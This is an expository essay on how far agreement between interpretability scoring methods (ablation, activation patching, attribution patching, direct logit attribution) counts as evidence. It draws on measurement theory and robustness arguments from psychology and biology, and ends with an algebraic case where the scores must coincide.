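# How Much Evidence It Is When Interpretability Methods That Share Assumptions Agree

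## Three ways to score a component and what their agreement is taken to show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by how its parts work. When studying a language model, they typically choose one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence, look for the parts of the model that produce it, and then describe what each part does. They find the parts by scoring them, and papers often report scores from two or three common methods because a result seems more reliable when more than one method finds it. How much more reliable it is depends on what the methods have in common, since two methods that rest on the same false assumption can agree on a wrong result.

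### One sentence on its way through a model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", while John is the subject. Researchers still use this much-studied task as a test bed, partly because the right answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is existing work to compare with (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

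The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on it keeps a running sum of vectors at every token position. This sum is the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through a few thousand simple nonlinear units called neurons. Heads and MLP layers alike take the residual stream as their input and add their output to it. Nothing in the stream gets overwritten, so at the last position, just before the model makes its prediction, the stream is a plain sum:

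$$z(x) = e(x) + \sum_c a_c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $e(x)$ is the starting vector at that position, and $a_c(x)$ is the output of component $c$. A component is any head, MLP layer, neuron, or connection between two of these that a researcher chooses to score. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference for this view of the architecture.

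To turn $z(x)$ into a prediction, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Over 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

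The logit difference has a practical advantage over the probability of "Mary" because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. Much of what the model does on this prompt is unrelated to which name to choose, such as recognising that the text is English and that a name should come next. The metric, written $M(x)$ below, is the single number a researcher picks to represent the behaviour.

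### Replacing a component and running the model again

The most obvious way to find out whether a component matters is to take it out. In ablation, a researcher replaces the component's output with some other value, the baseline $b$, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares:

$$s_{\text{abl}}(c) = M(x) - M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow b)$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the normal run and 2.9 with one head replaced, that head scores 0.6. A positive score means that the component raises the logit difference. (Some papers subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed.) Besides the normal run, the method needs one forward pass, or run of the model from input to output, for each component. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes little compute.

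Zero is the simplest baseline, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They suggested that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a sort of constant, so they used a mean instead. To compute it, they built prompts with the same templates but three unrelated random names in place of Mary, John and John, so that no name was the natural answer, and averaged each head's output over these prompts within a template. The replacement keeps whatever is constant across such prompts, such as the grammar, and removes what depends on the particular names.

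Activation patching is ablation with a baseline from one particular other prompt $x'$:

$$s_{\text{patch}}(c) = M(x) - M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a_c(x'))$$

For the example, $x'$ could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The two prompts differ in one word, so most of what a head does is the same on both, and patching doesn't change it. The score therefore measures how much of the preference for Mary over John depends on what the component carries about that one difference, which is narrower than what zero ablation measures. Patching takes one more forward pass than ablation, to run the model on $x'$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction,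 from the normal prompt into the contrasting one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports many such variants in the literature and little consensus about them.

### Estimating the result from gradients

Running one forward pass per component takes a lot of compute in a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted once per token position.

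Attribution patching, or AtP, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced for this purpose, replaces the separate runs with a first-order estimate:

$$s_{\text{AtP}}(c) = \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

The first factor is how far the patch would move each number in the component's output. The second is the gradient, which is how fast the metric would rise if that number rose a little. Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, which were 2 and 1 on the normal prompt and 0 and 1 on the contrasting prompt, and the gradient for the first number were 0.3. The patch would move the first number by 2 and leave the second unchanged, so AtP would predict a score of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The prediction is right if the metric changes at that rate over the whole distance from 2 to 0.

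AtP takes little compute because a single backward pass, which is also used to train networks, yields the gradients for all components at once. For a pair of prompts, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) used it to search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The contrasting prompt is optional. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) uses a head's mean output instead, and so estimates mean ablation for 1,600 heads at once. Integrated gradients is a slower, related method that averages the gradient over several points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version in which the line runs between the two inputs.

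### Reading a component's output directly

Direct logit attribution, or DLA, involves no replacement. Since the final residual stream is a sum, a researcher can pass each term of the sum through the final normalisation and the unembedding by itself:

$$s_{\text{DLA}}(c) = \frac{a_c(x)\,G}{\sigma(x)} \cdot \big(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}\big)$$

The two $w$'s are the unembedding columns for the two names, $G$ is a learned rescaling, and $\sigma(x)$ is the size of the whole final vector, which the model divides by. DLA keeps $\sigma(x)$ at its value from the normal run. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts an average, but this step is linear and doesn't interfere with the method.) One forward pass scores every component, and the scores add up to the logit difference, apart from the starting vector's share and any constant terms. Some researchers leave out the normalisation. Wang and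 colleagues did so when they plotted how strongly certain heads write towards each name, after finding that more complicated versions gave similar plots.

A DLA score measures how far a component's output pushes the prediction towards "Mary", ignoring what later layers do with that output. Ablation also measures the effects that pass through later layers. In the literature on causation, these two quantities are called the direct effect and the total effect.

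### Direct and total effect

Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output and holds every other component at the value it had on the normal run. The resulting change in the metric is the head's direct effect. If the later components run again and respond to the replacement, the change is its total effect. In the notation used so far:

$$\text{direct} = M(x) - M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow b,\ \text{all others as on the normal run})$$

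$$\text{total} = M(x) - M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow b)$$

The second line is the ablation score, so ablation measures the total effect relative to the baseline $b$ exactly. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the link between DLA and the direct effect. With the normalisation factor frozen, the logits are linear in the components' outputs. The direct effect of replacing $a_c$ with $b$, with the other outputs held fixed, is therefore the DLA score of $a_c$ minus the DLA score of $b$. With a zero baseline, the second term vanishes and DLA equals the direct effect. With a baseline from another prompt, the second term remains, but McGrath and colleagues expect it to be small as long as that prompt does not itself favour the same answer. AtP estimates the total effect, since its gradient runs back through all the later layers.

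The indirect-object task shows how much the direct and total effects can differ. Wang and colleagues found three heads late in the model, which they called name mover heads, that push strongly and directly towards the right name. Four other heads, in layers 7 and 8, matter because they turn the name movers' attention away from John. These four hardly write towards "Mary", so a researcher using only DLA would miss them, while one using ablation would find them. (To measure direct effects, the team used its own technique, path patching, which lets the MLP layers respond but not the other heads, so its "direct" is slightly broader than the definition above.) The total effect can also be smaller than the direct one when later parts of the model make up for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair.

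Researchers occasionally choose between the methods on these grounds. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that settle the conflict when a model's prompt contains worked examples that contradict each other. The paper uses logit attribution because it argues that activation patching would have picked out the wrong heads. It reasons that if a head only detects the conflict, replacing its output with its output on a consistent prompt leaves no conflict to settle, so the detector scores highly too.

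DLA and ablation can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Agreement between them indicates that most of the component's influence takes the direct path, except in the special case where the two scores are algebraically equal whatever the component does. Agreement between AtP and activation patching is different because the AtP score is an estimate of the activation patching score.

### How papers use agreement

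*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes how researchers commonly report patching and ablation side by side, as two ways of probing "the same causal object". Researchers differ considerably in what they want agreement between the two methods to show.

Researchers sometimes compare two methods to see whether the one that takes less compute can replace the other. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares AtP with full activation patching, head by head, in Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.983 and their top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, so the paper uses AtP to select heads. The rank correlation was only 0.60, probably because most heads have effects close to zero, where small errors change the order, while a few heads with large effects dominate the score correlation. This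 hardly matters for picking out the top heads. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes the same kind of check in models that control robots, treating the patching result as the ground truth. It reports a correlation of 0.946 for one model and a notably worse match for another.

Other papers use the agreement to support an account of what the model is doing. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied how two instruction-tuned models, from the Llama and Mistral families, choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet". They used activation patching, logit attribution, AtP on the connections, and probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on a few early heads were almost perfectly accurate at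 the "so" or "yet" token. Bhattacharyya and Wein took this as a sign that early layers contribute to the decision, and wrote that the patching results "further supported" it and confirmed the importance of the concepts the probes had found. The patching experiment they cite swaps a layer's entire output at that token. This shows that the position carries something the answer depends on. The patch cannot by itself show whether that something is the concept in the probe, such as the sentiment of the verb, because it swaps everything at once.

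*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. It proposes that certain heads act as "constraint managers", each ruling out digits already present in its own part of the grid. DLA shows such heads lowering the logits of exactly those digits. Under mean ablation, one head has a suppression gap of 1.43 logits in its own columns, compared with −0.17 in a control. This example comes closer to testing the heads' role, because the hypothesis predicts which digits' logits should fall and where, and a head that was merely important could have failed both predictions.

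### An accurate number and a correct role

Agreement between methods may support two different claims, and papers do not always say which one they have in mind.

One thing agreement is taken to show is that a score was computed accurately. If AtP gives a head 0.6, the metric should fall by 0.6 when that head is patched, and a researcher can settle whether it does by running the patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, by ranking all components with AtP, then working down the list with activation patching and discarding the false positives.

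The other claim is that the component plays the role that its name suggests, that a "name mover" moves names. No run of the model returns this as a number. A head could help with "Mary" on every prompt in the data set for some quite different reason, and its ablation, patching and AtP scores would all be positive and all be accurate. Wang and colleagues did not rest the name on such scores. They checked where the heads attend and found that it was mostly to the right name. They also simulated each head attending fully to a single name and looked at what it would write: for the three name movers the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This test could have failed with all the importance scores unchanged, which is why it adds something. (How well the published circuit as a whole stands up to a later audit is a separate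 matter.)

Several papers from 2026 make a similar distinction. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists "attribution faithfulness", whether scores reflect the causal effects of components, separately from "causal validity", whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) treats the search for heads whose removal damages a task as a way to find causal targets, without assigning them a meaning. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that a head ablation is "not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role". Even the words "necessary" and "sufficient" can overstate what a test shows. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) rank heads by a form of DLA, test sets of them by zero ablation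 and mean patching, and restrict both words to the outcomes of those tests.

### What the methods take for granted

Before computing any score, a researcher chooses the metric, the prompts, and what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues, for instance, studied only attention heads in their main experiments, not MLP layers. Researchers usually keep these choices the same when they switch methods, so using a second method doesn't test them.

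Other assumptions are built into the methods. AtP and DLA both treat the later layers as linear, AtP by extending the gradient and DLA by leaving those layers out. All the methods compare a component's output with a baseline, which for DLA is zero. Researchers also usually change or read one component at a time, while the others start from their normal state. Ablation and patching can handle a whole set at once, as Li and colleagues do, but for AtP and DLA the score of a set is just the sum of the single scores.

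| Method | Linear downstream model | Baseline | One component at a time | Choice of components | Metric | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | No: the later layers run again | Yes: zero or a mean | Usually; sets are possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation patching | No: the later layers run again | Yes: the activation on a contrasting prompt | Usually; sets are possible | Yes | Yes | Yes, in pairs |
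| AtP | Yes: the gradient on the normal run | Yes: the same as in the replacement it estimates | Yes: sets are sums of single scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually in pairs |
| DLA | Yes: later layers left out, normalisation frozen | Yes: zero, by implication | Yes: sets are sums of single scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Shared by** | AtP and DLA | All four, though the value may differ | All four in ordinary use | All four | All four | All four |

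## What measurement theory says about agreement between methods

Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since at least the 1950s. A person's answers to a questionnaire about honesty depend partly on how honest they are and partly on how they fill in questionnaires. When two questionnaires agree, either could be the reason. Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to separate the two in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), and researchers can apply most of their method to attention heads.

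### Agreement in the right places only

According to Campbell and Fiske, a measure should agree with different measures of the same trait (convergent validity) but not agree too well with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Their classic example of a failure is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtest in a test of ordinary mental alertness. These correlations were no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

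The methods also have to differ, and Campbell and Fiske treated this as a matter of degree. Reliability is at one end of their scale, and it is the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, such as the same test taken twice. Validity is at the other end, where the methods are as different as possible. AtP and activation patching are near the reliability end, since they share the metric, the prompts and the baseline, and AtP estimates the patching score. DLA and ablation differ more, but they still share the metric, the prompts and the choice of components.

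### The matrix and its rules

A single correlation between two methods cannot show how much of their agreement comes from the trait being measured. To find out, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of trait-and-method combinations, and these correlations fall into four kinds. The examples below come from a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprinted. The study measured traits such as courtesy and honesty by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test.

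| Kind of entry | Example | Correlation | Counterpart for attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Courtesy by ratings, measured for reliability | 0.82 | One behaviour and one method, on two sets of prompts |
| Same trait, different methods | Courtesy by ratings and by word association | 0.13 | One behaviour, two methods |
| Different traits, same method | Courtesy and honesty, both by ratings | 0.74 | Two behaviours, one method |
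| Different traits, different methods | Courtesy by ratings, honesty by word association | 0.06 | Two behaviours, two methods |

Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a matrix:

1. Correlations between different measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations, in its row and column, between measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
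3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits under the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. If courtesy goes with honesty more than with poise in the ratings, it should do so in the word-association test too.

The first rule is about convergence and the other three are about discrimination. The schoolchildren's data do badly on those three. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated with their ratings of honesty almost as strongly as the courtesy ratings correlated with themselves, while the two measures of courtesy barely correlated with each other.

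A reader who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that polite children are honest. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar problem in a study of attitudes to authority. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence for a general attitude to authority. On a checklist of traits, the correlation was 0.23, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10.

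Campbell and Fiske complained that psychologists seldom published the whole matrix and often reported only a single trait measured by two methods. An interpretability paper that reports patching and DLA scores for one behaviour covers the same part of the matrix.

### Method variance

Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, define method variance as variance that comes from the measurement method and not from the thing the researcher wants to measure. They use a simple formula for its effect on a correlation. Suppose that each score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, and that the three parts are unrelated. Let $t$ be the trait's share of the variance in a measure and $m$ the method's share. The correlation between measures $x$ and $y$ is then

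$$r_{xy} = R_T\sqrt{t_x t_y} + R_M\sqrt{m_x m_y}$$

where $R_T$ is the true correlation between the two traits and $R_M$ is the correlation between the two method parts.

For attitude questionnaires, Podsakoff and colleagues used published averages of 0.298 for the trait share, 0.407 for the method share and 0.556 for the correlation between methods. With these values, two unrelated attitudes would show a correlation of 0.556 × 0.407 = 0.226, and two attitudes that were the same would show 0.298 + 0.226, or about 0.52.

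The formula also shows why high agreement on one trait is ambiguous. If both methods measure the same trait, $R_T$ is 1. In one invented case, the trait accounts for 80% of each score and the method for 10%, and the method parts correlate at 0.3. The two methods then agree at 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83. In another, the trait accounts for 20% and the method for 70%, and the method parts correlate at 0.9. The agreement is 0.20 + 0.63, also 0.83. The cases can be told apart by having one of the methods measure a second, unrelated trait. The trait term is then zero, so the agreement drops to 0.03 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

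The typical size of method variance depends on the field. Podsakoff and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 matrices in which it averaged 26.3%, ranging from 15.8% in marketing to 30.5% in education. A later review, *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024), reports an average of 24% across seven such analyses. It also names researchers who think the problem is exaggerated, or even an urban legend. Method variance can raise a correlation, but it can also lower one, when the method parts correlate less strongly than the measures would without them. These percentages don't apply to attention heads, but the formula does, as long as the scores split into parts in roughly this way.

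### An invented matrix for attention heads

In the matrix for a language model, the traits are behaviours and the methods are DLA, AtP and ablation. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small replace the people who take the tests. Each combination of behaviour and method gives a list of 144 scores, one per head, and each entry in the matrix is the rank correlation between two lists. Mechanistic Validity, a website about evaluating claims in interpretability, proposes much the same adaptation.

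Method variance in this setting is anything that raises a head's rank regardless of the behaviour. A likely example is the length of the vector a head writes. DLA multiplies that vector by a fixed direction, AtP multiplies a difference between two such vectors by a gradient, and ablation swaps one such vector for another. A head that writes long vectors can therefore score highly under all three methods, on many kinds of prompt.

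The numbers below are invented. Behaviour A might be choosing the right name, and behaviour B might be choosing between a singular and a plural verb. The ranking is by absolute score, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities estimated from two separate sets of prompts.

| | A, DLA | A, AtP | A, ablation | B, DLA | B, AtP | B, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, DLA** | (0.94) | | | | | |
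| **A, AtP** | 0.80 | (0.94) | | | | |
| **A, ablation** | 0.80 | 0.86 | (0.93) | | | |
| **B, DLA** | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 | (0.94) | | |
| **B, AtP** | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | (0.92) | |
| **B, ablation** | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | (0.91) |

A paper about behaviour A alone would report correlations of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.86 between three methods, and most readers would be impressed. But DLA's ranking for behaviour A is closer to DLA's ranking for behaviour B (0.82) than to either of the other rankings for A. Of the six correlations between methods on the same behaviour, four fail the comparison with different behaviours under the same method. The two that pass are both between AtP and ablation, which is the pair with the most in common. (Campbell and Fiske's rule about patterns needs at least three behaviours, so it can't be applied here.)

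Different methods agree at 0.81 on average on the same behaviour and at 0.69 on different behaviours, so only the gap of about 0.12 is specific to the behaviour. Campbell and Fiske recommended looking at this gap when methods overlap, because the overlap raises both averages. They called the result relative validity and thought it might be all a researcher could hope for in practice.

The 0.69 could arise because the methods share a bias towards certain heads, or because the model uses the same heads for both behaviours. The researcher cannot tell which from the matrix without other grounds for thinking that the behaviours are unrelated. Either way, the agreement is weak support for a claim that these heads are specific to choosing a name. The scores may still be accurate, and removing a high-scoring head may well hurt behaviour A, but it would probably hurt behaviour B too.

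### Which measure of agreement to use

Whether two methods appear to agree can depend on the choice of correlation. If three of the 144 heads score 1.0 under both methods, and the other 141 score close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and no relation between the methods, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is about 0.98. Pearson's formula multiplies each head's distance from the mean under one method by its distance under the other, so the three heads far from the mean outweigh the rest. Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is only about 0.06. The gap between the score and rank correlations of AtP and patching in Llama-3.1-70B looks like a milder case of this effect.

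Neither number is wrong. The methods agree perfectly about which three heads are large, and not at all about the order of the others.

| Statistic | What it compares | Level expected by chance, with 144 heads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | The scores | 0 | A few large heads can decide it |
| Spearman correlation | The order of all heads | 0 | Heads near zero count as much as large ones |
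| Top-*k* overlap | The share of the *k* highest heads that both methods pick | *k*/144, or 14% for *k* = 20 | Depends on *k* |
| Jaccard index | Heads in both sets, divided by heads in either | About 8% for two sets of 20 | Falls when the sets differ in size |
| Cohen's kappa | Decisions on whether a head is in the circuit, corrected for chance | 0 | Depends on how rare circuit heads are |

Cohen's kappa is

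$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of heads on which the methods agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two methods each put 20 heads in a circuit and have 10 of them in common. They agree on those 10 and on the 114 heads that both leave out, so $p_o$ is 124/144, or 86%. That sounds high, but two random sets of 20 would agree on 76% of the heads, because most heads belong to neither set. Kappa is 0.42. For the same two sets, the top-20 overlap is 50% and the Jaccard index is 0.33. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* recommends Spearman for scores and kappa for circuit membership, and counts a kappa above 0.6 as substantial. Such cut-offs are conventions, and a paper that gives only one of these numbers leaves a good deal open. A scatter plot of the two sets of scores would settle most of it.

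These chance levels all assume that at least one method picks or orders heads at random. Two methods that both favour heads with large outputs will agree more than chance on any behaviour. The agreement between different methods on *different* behaviours, 0.69 in the invented matrix, is a stricter baseline, and measuring it only requires running the same methods on a second task.

Noise also keeps two unreliable measures from correlating strongly, even when they measure the same thing. The classical correction divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two methods correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. This correction is only approximate for rank correlations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, build such a correction into the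 matrix. They measure each trait with several items, estimate the correlations free of measurement error, and use statistical tests where Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Doing the same for heads would mean scoring each behaviour on several separate sets of prompts.

### Robustness, real and illusory

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem would have too many equations to solve and too many quantities to measure, so every usable model contains false simplifications. He proposed treating one problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

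Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from another with a continuous range of them. He then looked for the assumption that the two models shared. Both were used to find the best possible population and left out genetics, so he added a third model with an explicit gene.

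The same paper describes a case in which agreement between models was misleading. A standard equation for population growth and a quite different system of equations for predators and prey both imply that a species that can multiply faster will have a smaller average population. Levins traced both results to the same mathematical feature, which is that a higher growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. That feature was unintended, and adding a term for outside predation can reverse the result.

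Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, grouped such practices, including Campbell and Fiske's convergent validity, under the name robustness. A thing is robust if several independent ways of measuring, detecting or deriving it give the same answer. Wimsatt explained the benefit using reliability theory. If three derivations each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. The benefit shrinks when the failures have a common cause, and Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for the mistake of treating such failures as independent.

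Wimsatt's main case is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups over others as well as some individuals. By the late 1970s, biologists had published twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he went back to the models, he found that every one made at least three of the same five assumptions, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were biologically unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. One, for example, in effect let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups.

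Wimsatt blamed the pattern on a habit of thinking of groups as just collections of individuals, which made the same shortcuts seem natural to everyone. Prejudice against group selection does not explain it, because some of the modellers had been sympathetic to the idea. In interpretability, testing components one at a time could be a similar habit.

Epidemiologists have turned the idea into a working rule. In *Triangulation in Aetiological Epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) define triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. They add that agreement is most persuasive when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. To follow the rule, a researcher has to list how each method is likely to go wrong before checking whether the methods agree. By this standard, DLA and AtP are a poor pair if the concern is how later layers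 respond when a head's output changes, because neither computes that response. AtP extrapolates it from a gradient, and DLA leaves it out. Ablation is a better partner for either because it runs those layers.

### Objections to arguing from agreement

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins on logical grounds. If a researcher knows that one of several models is true, and they all imply a result, then the result is true. If all the models are false, their agreement proves nothing, and if nobody knows whether any of them is true, it proves nothing either. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that models are partly true and partly false. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, and let $V_1, V_2, \dots$ be the simplifications that vary between them. If the core implies the result $R$ together with each simplification, then

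$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

If the simplifications cover all the realistic possibilities, $R$ follows from $C$ alone. Whether $C$ is true is a separate matter, which Levins left to observation.

This reply works for Levins because his core is the biological idea he wants to examine. It works less well for scoring methods. DLA, AtP and ablation share, among other things, the metric, the prompts and the practice of taking one component at a time, and no researcher wants a result to depend on those. By Levins's own argument, agreement between the three methods shows that the result does not depend on the things that differ between them, but it leaves the shared part as uncertain as before.

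Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, examines the argument that robust results deserve more confidence because results from different models are probabilistically independent. She finds that this kind of independence is not achievable and that a weaker version of the argument also fails in most cases. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses her criticism and examines what incremental gains in confidence would require. It concedes that showing a result to be robust to one auxiliary assumption isn't enough to apply it to the real world.

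The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that agreement between methods matters much in science. In *Seeing Things* (2014) he examines well-known cases, including the mesosome, a structure that microscopists saw in bacteria and later dismissed as an artefact of how they prepared their samples. On his reading, scientists settled these cases by finding a procedure they had good reason to trust, and once they have one, a second procedure of unknown quality adds little.

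Hudson's advice seems right for the accuracy of AtP scores, since a researcher can run activation patching on the heads that matter and ignore the correlation. There is no such trusted procedure for determining a head's role. Campbell, in a passage Wimsatt quotes, described the same problem in psychology, where researchers can check their measures only against other imperfect measures. Comparing measures is then the best they can do, and it helps to make the measures as different as possible.

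Jacob Stegenga raised a more practical difficulty in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009). Different kinds of evidence often conflict, and scientists have no agreed way to combine them, so a principle about what to conclude when everything agrees has limited use. One reply is that disagreement is also informative. Campbell and Fiske listed three explanations for it: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. Wimsatt likewise included the study of failures in robustness analysis. But this reply works only if researchers report the methods that disagreed. If they try five methods and publish only the three that agree, readers can't tell how much evidence the agreement provides.

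### Where the analogy strains

A researcher can replace a head's output in a network and compute the result exactly, whereas a psychologist cannot change a person's honesty and leave everything else alone. Running the same prompt again gives the same number apart from tiny numerical differences, so "reliability" has to mean stability across prompts. Ablation is close to the perfect criterion that Campbell lacked, but only for the question of what happens to the metric when one particular value replaces another. The researcher still has to choose the replacement value.

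Campbell and Fiske assumed an adequate sample of individuals from a larger population. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small are all the heads it has, and the outputs of earlier heads affect later ones. The usual significance test for a correlation treats the cases as independent draws, so a small *p*-value is weaker evidence when the cases are heads than when they are people.

A deeper problem is that "importance" may not be one trait. Percy Bridgman, a physicist whom Campbell and Fiske cite as an opponent, held that different measuring operations define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. His view is reasonable for attention heads, since DLA measures a head's direct effect and ablation measures its total effect. A low correlation between the two measures therefore need not count against either method, and a high correlation is partly a finding about the model.

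What counts as a trait and what counts as a method also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske noted that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be what another wants to measure, and Marsh and colleagues treat traits and methods as equals in the matrix for that reason. A researcher looking for the heads that choose names will regard a general tendency to write long vectors as a nuisance, but someone deciding which heads to delete to make a model smaller might be interested mainly in that tendency.

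Finally, using the matrix assumes that two measures could have disagreed. Courtesy ratings and word associations are not mathematically related, so any correlation between them reflects something about the children being measured. But DLA, AtP and ablation are formulas applied to the same network, and for some components and baselines they reduce to the same expression, which makes their correlation 1 whatever the component does.

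## When the three scores must agree by algebra

Take a component that affects the output only by the direct path, so that no later layer responds to what it writes. Assume also that the final normalisation divides by the same number $\sigma$ whether or not the component is there. The logit difference is then a linear function of the component's output $a$:

$$M = u \cdot a + k, \qquad u = \frac{G\,(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

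The vector $u$ is the readout direction. It gives the weight of each number in $a$ in the choice of "Mary" over "John". The constant $k$ is what the rest of the model contributes, and it stays the same when $a$ changes. The gradient of $M$ with respect to $a$ is $u$ everywhere, so for a baseline $b$ the three scores are

$$s_{\text{DLA}} = u \cdot a$$

$$s_{\text{AtP}} = (a - b) \cdot u$$

$$s_{\text{abl}} = (u \cdot a + k) - (u \cdot b + k) = u \cdot (a - b)$$

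When only the direct path is measured and normalisation is frozen, AtP and ablation are equal for every baseline, and DLA equals both if the baseline is zero. Under these three conditions, the scores match for any weights and any prompt, even if the component has random weights or a researcher has misunderstood its role. Their agreement therefore shows only that the conditions hold.

AtP and ablation need less than this. They match whenever the metric responds linearly to the component's output, through whatever layers the influence passes.

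### An example with two numbers

Suppose the component outputs (2, 1), the readout direction is (1, −1), and the rest of the model contributes 2.5 to the metric. DLA gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. Replacing the output with (0, 0) lowers the metric from 3.5 to 2.5, so zero ablation also gives 1. AtP takes the dot product of the change (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −1), which is again 1.

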